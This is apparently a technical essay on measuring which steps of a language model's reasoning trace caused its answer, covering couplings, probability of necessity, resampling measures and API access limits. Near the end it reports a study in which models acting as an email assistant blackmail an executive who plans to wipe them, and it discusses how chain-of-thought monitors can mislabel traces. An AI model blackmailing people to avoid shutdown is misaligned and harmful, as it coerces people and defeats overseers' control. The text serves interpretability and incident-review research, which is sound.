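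Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They edited GPT2-XL with a technique meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris without changing anything else, then replayed 500 continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The edited model's versions differed from the originals by roughly 10 to 15% in normalised edit distance, so the edit had side effects. Among 75 sentences that had placed the Louvre in Paris, the location changed to Rome in 54.6% of the replayed versions and remained Paris in the rest.

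Replaying the same draws without the edit would have reproduced every sentence exactly, so the differences must come from the edit. This is good evidence that a change affected the text, but neither study tested whether a reasoning step caused a final answer. Chatzi and colleagues suggest that replays could measure how much different parts of an output contribute to its conclusion.

### The verdict depends on the coupling

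A coupling is a rule that determines which random draws the actual and counterfactual runs share. Three couplings for the payment decision show how much this rule matters. Suppose the software draws one number between 0 and 1, and when the sentence about the manager is present, the agent approves the payment if the number is below 0.9.

With the alternative sentence, the agent might approve if the same number is below 0.3. Whenever it approves with the alternative, it then also approves with the sentence. The software might instead draw a separate number for the alternative, which makes the two outcomes independent, or it might use the same number but have the agent approve with the alternative if the number is 0.7 or more. In all three cases, the agent approves 90% of the time with the sentence and 30% of the time without it.

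| Draws in the two runs | Runs in 100 that approve either way | PN when the rates are 0.9 and 0.3 | PN when both rates are 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, in a fixed order | 30 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Independent | 27 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Opposed | 20 | 0.78 | 1 |

In the first row, for example, PN is (90 − 30)/90. Sharing the draws in a fixed order gives the lowest value the rates allow, and opposing them gives the highest. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) extends this result to chains of yes-or-no events. If each event in a chain can only make the next one more likely, the probability that removing the cause would have prevented the outcome is at its minimum.

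When both rates are 0.5, the coupling alone decides whether the choice of sentence changed every outcome or none.

Gumbel-max gives the value in the first row for a single choice between two tokens. Only the difference between the two random numbers, "approve" minus "hold", matters. The agent approves if this difference is more than −2.20 with the sentence, or more than 0.85 with the alternative. Any difference large enough for approval with the alternative is also large enough with the sentence, so PN is 0.67.

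Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a uniqueness theorem. The theorem covers samplers that add independent random numbers from one distribution to the tokens' scores and pick the token with the highest total. With three or more tokens, such a sampler reproduces the model's probabilities only if that distribution is Gumbel. But a language model doesn't have to choose tokens this way. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that other samplers would give different counterfactuals, some of which would also satisfy counterfactual stability.

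### From one token to a whole trace

Counterfactual stability applies to one token at a time. It does not guarantee that the decision the reviewer cares about, which may come hundreds of tokens later, will be stable.

Suppose the agent writes "Is the invoice complete?", answers yes or no with equal probability, and approves the payment if the answer is yes. The alternative step is "Is anything missing?", which the agent also answers yes or no with equal probability, but it approves if the answer is no. The approval rate is 50% in both cases. Because "yes" and "no" have the same probabilities after either question, the Gumbel-max replay always repeats the original word. This always reverses the decision, so PN is 1. If the agent had instead made a single choice between approving and holding the payment, Gumbel-max would have given a PN of 0 at the same rates.

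Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a similar failure in a text adventure. An agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. A replay makes the token "2" more likely, so the cautious choice in the first scene makes a reckless one more likely in the second. They propose carrying over the meaning of the action, such as caution, instead of the token. This produces more sensible comparisons, but someone has to choose the categories of meaning, and different categories can lead to different counterfactuals.

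A replacement sentence with more tokens than the original also causes a problem, because researchers have to decide which saved draw to use for the first token after it. Even if they choose sensibly, the two texts will diverge, and a draw that once determined whether the model wrote "invoice" or "request" may now determine something unrelated. Chatzi and colleagues warn that Gumbel-max loses its guarantee of counterfactual stability under top-p sampling, a common setting that Macar and colleagues used in their resampling study.

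The general bounds still hold, because they cover every possible coupling. For rates of 0.9 and 0.3, replaying a long trace must give a PN between 0.67 and 0.78. If the two texts soon have little in common, the shared draws may behave much like independent ones, and PN could be near 0.70. But the rule for choosing single tokens isn't enough to calculate the value.

### A fresh sample as the counterfactual

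Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that there is nothing to replay, because if a model's output is meant to be random, the probabilities are a basic part of the process and there are no hidden numbers behind them to recover. On this view, one can find out what the model might have written with a different prompt by running it on that prompt. Each new output is one possible counterfactual, and the probability of each answer is its ordinary probability given the new prompt.

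In his theory, an observed run shows only that these particular inputs led to this particular output. Each part of the process keeps its actual result in the counterfactual if its inputs would be the same, and draws again if they would differ. Each token in a language model depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the input to every later draw, and none of the original results carry over. Likewise, changing a step in a trace leaves the text before it as it was, but everything after it is a fresh sample.

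Zhou and Sun analyse a chain of events that helps show why this feature of language models matters. A cause raises the probability of an intermediate event from 30% to 60%, and the intermediate event raises the probability of an outcome from 20% to 80%. All three have occurred. If the outcome depends only on the intermediate event, its result stays the same whenever the intermediate event would still have happened without the cause. By Beckers's rule, the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause is then 0.56. If the outcome depends on the whole history, as a model's answer does, it is drawn again in every case and the probability is 0.62. Without any assumption about the draws, Zhou and Sun find only that the probability lies between 0.375 and 1.

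For a step in a trace, Beckers's view gives PN = 1 − q, the same formula Watson and Beckers reached for independent outcomes. For the payment, PN is 0.7, as in the table's row for independent draws. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) also shows that PN has a single value if we assume the relevant random responses are independent.

Beckers uses a small example to show the problem with insisting on hidden draws. A model gives an answer at rate p with one input and at rate q with another, and a hidden variable determines the outcome of each run. Its four values correspond to the four kinds of run in the earlier discussion of outcome rates. Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.5. Out of 100 runs, 30 might give the answer only with the first input, 50 only with the second, and 20 never. Every run that gave the answer with the first input would then have failed to give it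 with the second, so PN is 1. Alternatively, 30 runs might give the answer with both inputs, 20 only with the second, and 50 never, so PN is 0. If we instead draw a fresh sample for the second input, PN is 0.5.

Beckers's claim that the counterfactual probabilities in this example are "entirely unbounded" is true only for some rates. PN can range from 0 to 1 if p is no greater than q and the two add up to no more than 1. For the payment, PN stays between 0.67 and 0.78 whatever the hidden variable is, so the dispute over hidden draws makes little practical difference. It makes a large difference when the two rates are similar and neither is close to 0 or 1.

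Beckers also objects that counterfactual stability favors outcomes close to the actual one. If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probability whatever the prompt, stability requires that the counterfactual number match the actual one. A fresh sample would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it. Gumbel-max also shifts probabilities in ways that stability doesn't require. In one example with three possible results, stability rules out neither of the two that are possible with the new input. Their ordinary probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60, but the replay gives 0.35 and 0.65.

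### Did the computer fix the draws anyway?

The obvious reply to Beckers is that language models run on ordinary computers. Taken literally, this means that the pseudo-random number generator fixed every draw in the recorded run, and that there is a definite fact about what the program would have written if a different sentence had been in place. A reviewer could find out what it would have written if the operator logged the generator's state and can reproduce the calculation exactly.

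Beckers accepts that this reading is coherent but thinks it answers the wrong question. If the software takes its seed from the clock, the answer to "what would the model have written if the prompt had been different?" could change when we add "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday", even though the day has nothing to do with the model's reasoning. He also points out that a Gumbel-max replay follows the literal reading only if the model originally used Gumbel-max. Otherwise, the replay simulates a different program with the same outcome probabilities.

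For an incident review, Beckers has the better argument. A reviewer wants to know whether the agent's reasoning led to the approval, and the time on the server's clock is not part of that reasoning. A literal replay is still the right way to answer a narrower question, such as whether a log is authentic.

But the formula PN = 1 − q is also awkward, because it doesn't depend on p. In the earlier example, an agent deletes a log file in 3% of runs, with or without a suspicious sentence. The formula gives a 97% probability that the deletion would not have happened without the sentence. This is correct in the sense that a new run would probably have turned out differently, but it would be just as true of any other sentence with no effect. The 97% reflects only how rare the deletion is. A reviewer who reports 1 − q should always give the average effect, p − q, next to it.

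Epidemiologists have faced the same choice. In their standard framework, a person exposed to a hazard either would or would not have fallen ill without it. Robins and Greenland allowed for a stochastic counterfactual, in which the person would have had some probability of falling ill without the exposure. VanderWeele and Robins later extended the idea to combinations of causes that jointly produce an outcome. For the recorded payment, the stochastic counterfactual is that the agent would have had a 30% chance of approving the request with the alternative sentence.

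This statement is better supported for a language model than for a patient. Two people with the same exposure may have different risks, but every rollout starts from the same prefix, so p and q are probabilities for that particular run rather than averages over a mixed population. The reviewer can therefore estimate the run's chance of approval without the sentence as precisely as the sampling budget allows. It is still an open question whether, beyond that chance, there is a yes-or-no fact about whether the run would have ended in approval without the sentence.

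### Identical text, opposite labels

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that labels made by replaying a trace are unreliable. To make these labels, researchers fix the seed, change one thing, and call that thing influential if the answer flips. The paper examines whether details in a prompt, such as a patient's sex, influenced a medical diagnosis, but the argument applies equally to a step in a trace.

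Changing a detail alters the probabilities of later tokens slightly, even if the model treats the detail as irrelevant to its answer. Eventually a different token is chosen, which changes the rest of the text and may change the answer. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. Neither does setting the temperature to zero, because a small change in the probabilities can still change which token is most likely.

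They then consider two seeds that produce exactly the same text, which can happen because a range of random numbers leads to each token. After the change, the two seeds may lead to different tokens, so that one answer flips and the other doesn't. In the simplest version of the payment decision, the agent approves after the sentence about the manager if the random number is below 0.9, so 0.2 and 0.6 both lead to approval. With the alternative sentence, it approves only if the number is below 0.3, so the run with 0.2 would still end in approval and the run with 0.6 would not. The sentence would count as influential in the 0.6 trace but not in the 0.2 trace, although the two traces are identical word for word.

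The two labels differ because the runs used different random numbers, not because of anything in the text. A supporter of the literal reading could argue that both labels are still correct, since the runs really were different. Even so, a monitor receives only the text, so nobody could fairly expect it to tell the two traces apart.

At zero temperature this objection about seeds doesn't apply, because there are no random draws. If replacing a sentence flips the answer, the original sentence was necessary in the strict sense that the run would have ended differently with the alternative. But replacing "probably" with "likely" might flip the answer too, so the flip doesn't show that the sentence's meaning mattered. Bürger and colleagues study systematic influence, which shows up across many runs, and conclude that researchers have to measure it from the distribution of answers.

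### What shared draws are good for

The average effect of a step does not depend on the coupling, because p and q are the same under every coupling. Researchers can therefore choose the coupling that gives the most precise estimate. If they run n pairs of rollouts, one with the step and one without it in each pair, the variance of the estimated effect is

[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2C] / n,

where C is the covariance between the two outcomes in a pair. The covariance is positive if the paired runs tend to end in the same way, and it is zero if the draws are independent. The table gives the variance for a single pair (n = 1).

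| p | q | Shared, in a fixed order | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the payment example, sharing the draws in a fixed order cuts the variance by a fifth, so a reviewer could get the same precision from 80 shared-draw pairs as from 100 independent ones. When the rates are 0.95 and 0.90, it cuts the variance by about two-thirds. The reduction is largest for small effects, which are the hardest to detect. Beckers objects to replays as a general account of counterfactuals, but notes that shared draws have let researchers compare the quality of different language models with fewer samples.

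These figures are for a single yes-or-no draw. In a long trace, the benefit of sharing draws will shrink as the paired texts diverge. If similar words lead to opposite decisions, as in the invoice example, sharing draws makes the estimate less precise than independent draws would. A reviewer can compute the covariance from the first few dozen pairs and switch to independent draws if it is close to zero or negative.

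## What does resampling a step measure?

Researchers who resample a step must choose which effect to measure. Four measures are in use, and they can rank the steps of one trace in very different orders. The measures differ in whether researchers let the model finish its reasoning, what they replace the step with, and how they compare the answers.

Three of the measures use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If two distributions give answer a the probabilities P(a) and Q(a), the divergence is

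D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln[P(a) / Q(a)].

In the payment example, if P is the distribution without the sentence about the manager, the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.03.

### Forced-answer importance

The cheapest measure cuts the reasoning short. Researchers stop the model just before a step, add words that make it answer at once, and repeat this many times to get a distribution of answers, F(before). They do the same just after the step to get F(after). Forced-answer importance is

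D(F(before) ‖ F(after)).

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled the model's answer 100 times at every sentence by adding "Therefore, the final answer is" and the opening of the box in which the model writes its answer. Each sample takes only a few tokens.

The drawback of forcing an answer is that the model can't act on what it has just written. Suppose a step starts a calculation that takes another 20 steps. Answers forced just before and just after that step will be much the same, so the step scores close to zero, and the line where the result appears gets the high score instead. In the payment example, a forced answer shows what the agent would decide if it stopped thinking right after the sentence about the manager, but in the recorded run it may have gone on to check whether the manager really had signed off.

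### Resampling and counterfactual importance

Resampling importance lets the model finish. Researchers sample rollouts from the prefix that ends just before the step and from the prefix that includes it. If A(before) and A(after) are the two distributions of final answers, resampling importance is

D(A(before) ‖ A(after)).

Rollouts that start after one sentence also start before the next, so one set at each position covers the whole trace. This still takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At 100 rollouts per sentence, an average trace needs about 14,400 rollouts, or roughly 30 million tokens if a typical rollout is half as long as the trace.

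A model that continues from just before a step may write the same thing again in other words, and such a rollout says little about what happens without the step. Counterfactual importance therefore keeps only the rollouts whose replacement sentence has a different meaning:

D(A(before, different replacements only) ‖ A(after)).

To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues used a small embedding model, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A replacement counted as different if its similarity to the original was below 0.8. This cut-off came from the median similarity of all pairs of original and resampled sentences in their data, not from a judgement about when two sentences mean different things. About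 half of all replacements therefore counted as different.

### What Thought Anchors found

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek's open reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH dataset and picked ten hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence can change the result far more on such problems than on ones the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For each problem, they took one trace that ended in the correct answer and one that ended in a wrong answer, for 20 traces in total. They left out the sentences that came after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed on an answer.

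Another language model, GPT-4o, sorted the sentences into eight types. The most common was active computation, such as algebra or arithmetic, with 33% of sentences. Fact retrieval made up 20%, plan generation 16%, and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, 14%.

Computation sentences had the highest forced-answer importance, but planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than computation and fact retrieval sentences. This makes sense because a calculation changes the answer the model would give if it had to stop there, but once the model has decided to do that calculation, it will usually carry it out however the next sentence begins. The decision itself could more easily have gone another way. Consistent with this, resampling changed the meaning of planning and uncertainty sentences more often than that of computation sentences. The researchers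 repeated the resampling on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the same ten problems, and again found that planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance.

The base-16 problem described earlier shows the contrast within one trace. The estimated chance of reaching the right answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, which suggests converting the number to decimal. No other sentence in the trace has higher counterfactual importance. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal this importance, because the only total the model has worked out by then is 20. It first gets 19 at sentence 41, after a long run of routine arithmetic that sentence 13 started. The model then detects the conflict between its two answers, repeats the conversion, and works out at sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

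Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three of them, including "Let me think about the conversion process," led to wrong answers. The other two led to the right answer, but one of these, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first," makes the same suggestion as the original. Counting this rollout as a case "without" the step will understate what the suggestion contributed.

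The outcome in p − q can be a later sentence instead of the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much a sentence changes the probability that a particular later sentence, or one very like it, appears. In one problem, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Much later, totalling the 4s at 187 lowered the probability that the model would recheck the hundreds place by 0.22. An incident reviewer could use the same method to find which earlier sentence made an agent likely to write that the manager had signed off.

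*Thought Anchors* also includes two measures from inside the network. Attention heads are the components that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some of them concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks. Sentences that received more of this attention tended to have larger effects on later sentences when resampled, with an average correlation of 0.22. In a separate experiment, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the predictions for later tokens changed. The effects agreed with the resampling results in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. This agreement supports the resampling results overall, but it is too weak for attention to replace resampling when assessing a particular sentence.

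### What KL divergence leaves out

KL divergence measures how much a step changes the distribution of answers, but not which answer it makes more likely. A sentence that cuts approvals from 70% to 10% has the same divergence, 1.03, as one that raises them from 30% to 90%, because the calculation treats "approve" and "hold" alike. Du and colleagues object that a high resampling importance score therefore doesn't show whether the step moved the model towards the answer it gave or away from it.

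They also point out that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the score. In the invented figures below, the correct answer is 19, and 20 and 21 are wrong.

| | 19 | 20 | 21 | Divergence from "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 50% | 40% | 10% | – |
| After a step that swaps the wrong answers | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.42 |
| After a step that helps | 80% | 16% | 4% | 0.22 |

The step that leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged scores nearly twice as high as the one that raises it by 30 percentage points. This ranking is useful for finding any step that changed the model's course, but misleading for explaining why the model answered 19.

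For a claim about one trace, the bigger problem is that a divergence doesn't determine the bounds on the probability of necessity (PN). When a sentence raises approvals from 30% to 90%, PN is at least 0.67. When a sentence cuts approvals from 70% to 10%, the divergence is the same, but the rates allow any PN from 0 to 1 for an approval that still occurs. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the counts of each answer along with the divergence, since they already need the counts to calculate it. The counts also show whether an answer turns up before the step but in none of the rollouts after it. In that case the formula divides by zero, and the score depends on how the researchers adjust the zero.

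### Advantage

Advantage is a simple difference between two rates. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and the advantage of a move is how much better it is than what the program would do on average from the same position. For a step in a trace,

advantage = p − v,

where p is the rate of the answer when the model continues from the prefix that includes the step, and v is the rate when it continues freely from the prefix before the step. Du and colleagues mostly count rollouts that reach the original trace's final answer, whether right or wrong, which suits a reviewer who wants to explain what a model did. In another version, the outcome is a correct answer.

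A step's advantage can be positive or negative, and shifts in probability among the other answers don't affect it. The advantages of consecutive steps add up to the total change in the rate, because the rate after one step is the rate before the next. Suppose the agent approves in 40% of rollouts that start from the request alone, and a trace ends in approval. The rate goes from 0.4 to 1, so the steps' advantages must total 0.6, however many steps there are. If one step has an advantage of 0.8, the advantages of the others must total −0.2.

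The types of step that stand out under this measure only partly match those in *Thought Anchors*. Du and colleagues measured how often each type was consequential, meaning that it changed the rate by more than ten percentage points. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-1.7B wrote fewer steps of doubt and self-checking, but these were the most often consequential types in traces that ended in a correct answer. The result for doubt agrees with *Thought Anchors*. With thinking mode on, calculation and doubt were the most often consequential. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the most often consequential step was the statement of the final answer, with thinking on or off. The two studies used different models, divided their traces into different units and summarised the effects differently, so their results don't contradict each other. But a reviewer can't dismiss a sentence just because it is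 a calculation.

### How advantage relates to p − q

The rate v mixes two kinds of rollout. In some, the model writes an equivalent of the original step, and in the rest it writes something different. Let r be the probability that it writes an equivalent step, and assume that equivalent steps lead to the answer at the same rate, p. Let q be the average rate over all the different steps the model might write. Then

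v = rp + (1 − r)q,

and subtracting this from p gives

advantage = p − rp − (1 − r)q = (1 − r)(p − q).

Advantage is therefore the step's average effect times the chance that the model would have written something else. The table shows this calculation for the payment, where p is 0.9 and q is 0.3.

| Chance of an equivalent step, r | Rate when the model continues freely, v | Advantage | Resampling importance | Usable comparisons in 100 rollouts |
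|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.03 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 5 |

The average effect is 0.6 in every row, and counterfactual importance is 1.03. If the agent would write an equivalent sentence 95% of the time, advantage is 1/20 of the average effect, and resampling importance is less than 1/200 of counterfactual importance. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that resampling importance may overestimate the importance of sentences that usually reappear in a similar form. If similar sentences lead to the same answers, it instead underestimates their importance.

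The same gap appears in their measure of how one sentence affects a later one. Their formula uses only replacements with a different meaning, which gives p − q. The pseudocode in their appendix counts all replacements, which gives the smaller quantity (1 − r)(p − q).

For the recorded approval, PN is between 0.67 and 0.78 when calculated with q = 0.3, and between 0.03 and 0.14 when the same formulas use v = 0.87 instead. Both ranges are correct, but they refer to different alternatives. The higher range is for a run in which the agent writes a sentence with a different meaning, while the lower is for one in which the sentence is simply resampled, and 95 times in 100 the new sentence means the same thing. A reviewer who says only that the approval "didn't depend on" the sentence could mean either. If the advantage is low because r is high, the sentence may still have been essential to the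 approval, and the reviewer should look further back for whatever made the agent so likely to write it.

Du and colleagues regard a low advantage in such cases as correct, because the step adds nothing to what someone could already predict from the prefix. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will do. Determining whether a line of thought was needed for the answer requires estimating q, using rollouts that follow a different line of thought.

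### The trouble with filtering by similarity

Such rollouts are scarce when r is high, which is Du and colleagues' main objection to counterfactual importance. As a model's next step becomes more predictable, the number of different replacements approaches zero and the estimate becomes very noisy. With r at 0.95, a reviewer who samples 100 rollouts can expect about five usable ones. If the true approval rate among them is 30%, the reviewer has about a one in six chance of seeing no approvals and estimating q as 0, and about the same chance of seeing three or more and estimating q as 0.6 or higher. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure is unreliable with fewer than ten different replacements. Dividing the advantage by 1 − r doesn't help, because when r is 0.95 this also multiplies the sampling error by 20.

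The filter also requires judging whether two steps mean the same thing. Du and colleagues prove the relation between the two measures for steps that match word for word. The chance of an exact match is usually tiny for a whole sentence, so under that definition advantage and p − q are almost equal. The large gaps in the table arise only when paraphrases count as the same step. Du and colleagues chose not to test a measure that allows paraphrases because it is hard to say when two differently worded steps count as different. An embedding model may score "the manager has signed off" and "the manager has not signed off" as equivalent because they share nearly all their words.

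If paraphrases lead to the answer at a different rate, the simple formula needs another term. Let p′ be the average rate over equivalent steps. Then

advantage = r(p − p′) + (1 − r)(p − q).

If paraphrases of the sentence about the manager lead to approval 85% of the time instead of 90%, the advantage is 0.0475 + 0.03, or about 0.08. More than half of that would come from the recorded sentence's exact wording and the rest from its meaning. Reviewers can check for an effect of wording by sampling rollouts from a few paraphrases.

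Researchers could also edit the step or write the replacement themselves, which guarantees a different meaning but puts words in the trace that the model might never have produced. Even after a replacement with a different meaning, the model may return to the original idea a few sentences later.

### What access researchers need

All four measures require the full text of the trace and a way to make the model continue from a chosen point inside it. In this technique, called prefilling, the user supplies the beginning of the model's output and the model writes the rest. The model version and sampling settings must also match those of the recorded run, or the rollouts will come from a different process.

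The agent's environment also has to match its state at the chosen point. The prefix already contains the results that tools returned before then, but later tool calls act on the environment as it is now. If the first rollout approves the payment and marks the invoice as paid, the second may look up the invoice, find that it is paid and stop. To prevent this, the reviewer has to restore the files, databases and accounts to their state at the chosen point before every rollout. Where that is impossible, as with a live website, the reviewer can use software to imitate the tool's replies, though these may differ from what the agent would have seen. The reviewer should also ensure that no rollout can send real money.

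Most leading developers don't give customers this access. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models reject any request that prefills the reply, and tells customers to leave out temperature and top-p. Anthropic also encrypts the reasoning. According to its *Preserved thinking*, customers must send the encrypted blocks back with exactly the same instructions, tools and messages that produced them, or the request fails. Customers can have the blocks removed instead, but the model then continues without seeing its earlier reasoning, so the result no longer applies to the recorded trace. The rule covers all accounts using these two models. For several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule to stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's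 reasoning without permission. Users could get Claude to print the encrypted reasoning by editing the earlier conversation.

OpenAI doesn't show customers the reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but its API can return the reasoning in encrypted form for use in later requests. Google's *Thought signatures*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes a similar encrypted record that customers must return when Gemini 3 uses tools. Google provides a dummy signature for inserting a tool call that the model didn't make, although it strongly discourages this. A researcher could use the dummy signature to test the effect of a different tool call, but not of different reasoning.

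Under these restrictions, a customer can still resample more coarsely by sending the same unaltered history many times and counting what the model does next. This works at the boundaries between messages or tool calls, so it can't isolate the effect of a sentence inside the reasoning, but it can show how likely an agent was to approve a payment after looking up an invoice.

DeepSeek is an exception among the companies that host their own models. Its *Chat Completions API* describes a test feature that accepts the beginning of a chain of thought and has the model continue from there. The service returns the reasoning as text and can report the probability of each reasoning token. Users can't change the temperature in thinking mode, but this isn't a problem if the recorded run used the same temperature.

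Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has all the access that resampling needs, except to the agent's surroundings. This also applies to OpenAI's open models, since OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host them can pass the raw reasoning on to users. Bogdan and colleagues and Du and colleagues both worked with open models. An outside reviewer investigating an incident that involved a closed model would need the developer to run the rollouts or grant special access. Repeating the test on an open model would give that model's p and q, which may differ greatly from those of the model that took the action.

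## How can a step be replaced or kept out without distorting the trace?

The rate without the step, q, is undefined until someone specifies how the step is removed or replaced. A reviewer of the payment could delete the sentence about the manager and let the agent continue, write a substitute by hand, or borrow a sentence from another trace. The reviewer could also use an on-policy replacement, which is a different sentence that the agent sampled at that point. These choices give different values of q, and therefore different values of the probability of necessity (PN). The table uses invented rates, with p fixed at 0.9.

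| What takes the sentence's place | What the agent does next | q | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Writes the same thought again half the time | 0.60 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| A sentence about office furniture from another trace | Ignores it and carries on as before | 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| A handwritten "the manager has refused to sign off" | Holds nearly every payment | 0.05 | 0.94 to 1 |
| A different sentence that the agent sampled | Follows another line of thought | 0.30 | 0.67 to 0.78 |

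Each range is correct for its own alternative. The handwritten refusal gives the agent a new reason to hold the payment, so q may be low more because of the substitute than because the original step was removed. The sentence about furniture is irrelevant to the payment, so the agent returns to the reasoning it was already following.

Deletion can also mean cutting a sentence from a finished trace and keeping the later steps, but those steps still contain whatever the sentence led to. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could recover the correct answer from the other steps even after researchers tampered with an important one. Marking the gap also makes a small difference. When *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) removed 90% of the steps from a DeepSeek model's traces, accuracy was 68% with outright deletion and 70% with "and then"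 in each gap.

With on-policy replacement, q is an average over the different sentences s that the model might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one:

q = Σₛ P(s | prefix, s differs from the step) × P(answer | prefix, s).

A handwritten edit tests only one replacement sentence, which the model might almost never write. For an incident review, it makes sense to weight replacements by how likely the model is to write them, because the reviewer wants to know what the agent would have done if it had taken another path open to it. Handwritten edits are suited to testing whether outside text could steer the agent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) mentions manipulated tool outputs, retrieved documents and traces passed on by other agents as cases where a model has to continue from a wrong step that it didn't write.

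### Cutting traces short and planting mistakes

Early tests truncated or edited the trace. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, where its traces averaged only four sentences. In one test, the researchers cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and asked for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Forced-answer importance derives from this test and shares its main weakness, which is that the model can't continue reasoning from what it has just written.

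In a second test, another language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Averaged over the positions of the mistake, the answer changed about half the time on algebra problems and 7% of the time on the easiest science questions.

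Lanham and colleagues compared each new answer with the recorded one. The model sampled its continuations at random, so some answers might have changed even if the original sentence had stayed. To separate those changes from the effect of the mistake, a reviewer also needs to measure p with rollouts that continue from the original sentence. This comparison matters less for the test's purpose, which was to find tasks on which a model largely ignores its reasoning.

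Jia and Mu applied a similar test to much more data. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, had answered correctly. They then altered one step in the model's reasoning trace, cut the trace after that step and had the model continue.

| Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Wrong answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
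| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

They conclude that written reasoning constrains the answer more on tasks the model finds difficult. Across all their data, task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. But the kind of edit can matter a lot on a particular task. On multistep arithmetic problems, altering a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations. Verbal edits, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, did so in only 19 to 24% of continuations on the computational puzzles, which include those arithmetic problems. A reviewer who tried only one kind of edit could easily misjudge how much a step in these problems mattered.

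It is also hard to tell what a model did with a planted error when it still reached the right answer. Jia and Mu had a language model label such continuations, and the share labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the labelling instructions.

### Editing a plan to blackmail someone

Macar and colleagues compared off-policy edits, which insert text the model would probably not have written at that point, with on-policy ones. In their main scenario, the model plays an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns that the new chief technology officer is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 p.m. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. They also tested edits in a whistleblowing scenario.

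The researchers tried to steer the model away from these actions by inserting a sentence that, for example, expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy ones, they sampled a batch of sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

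Most off-policy edits barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers chose the five most influential positions in each trace, but the pattern was similar at random positions in the blackmail traces. Even likely-sounding sentences that an agent constructed using token probabilities had less effect than resampled ones.

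The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion and recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Plan changed: blackmail | Plan changed: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
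| Resampled (on-policy) | 67.4% | 87.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
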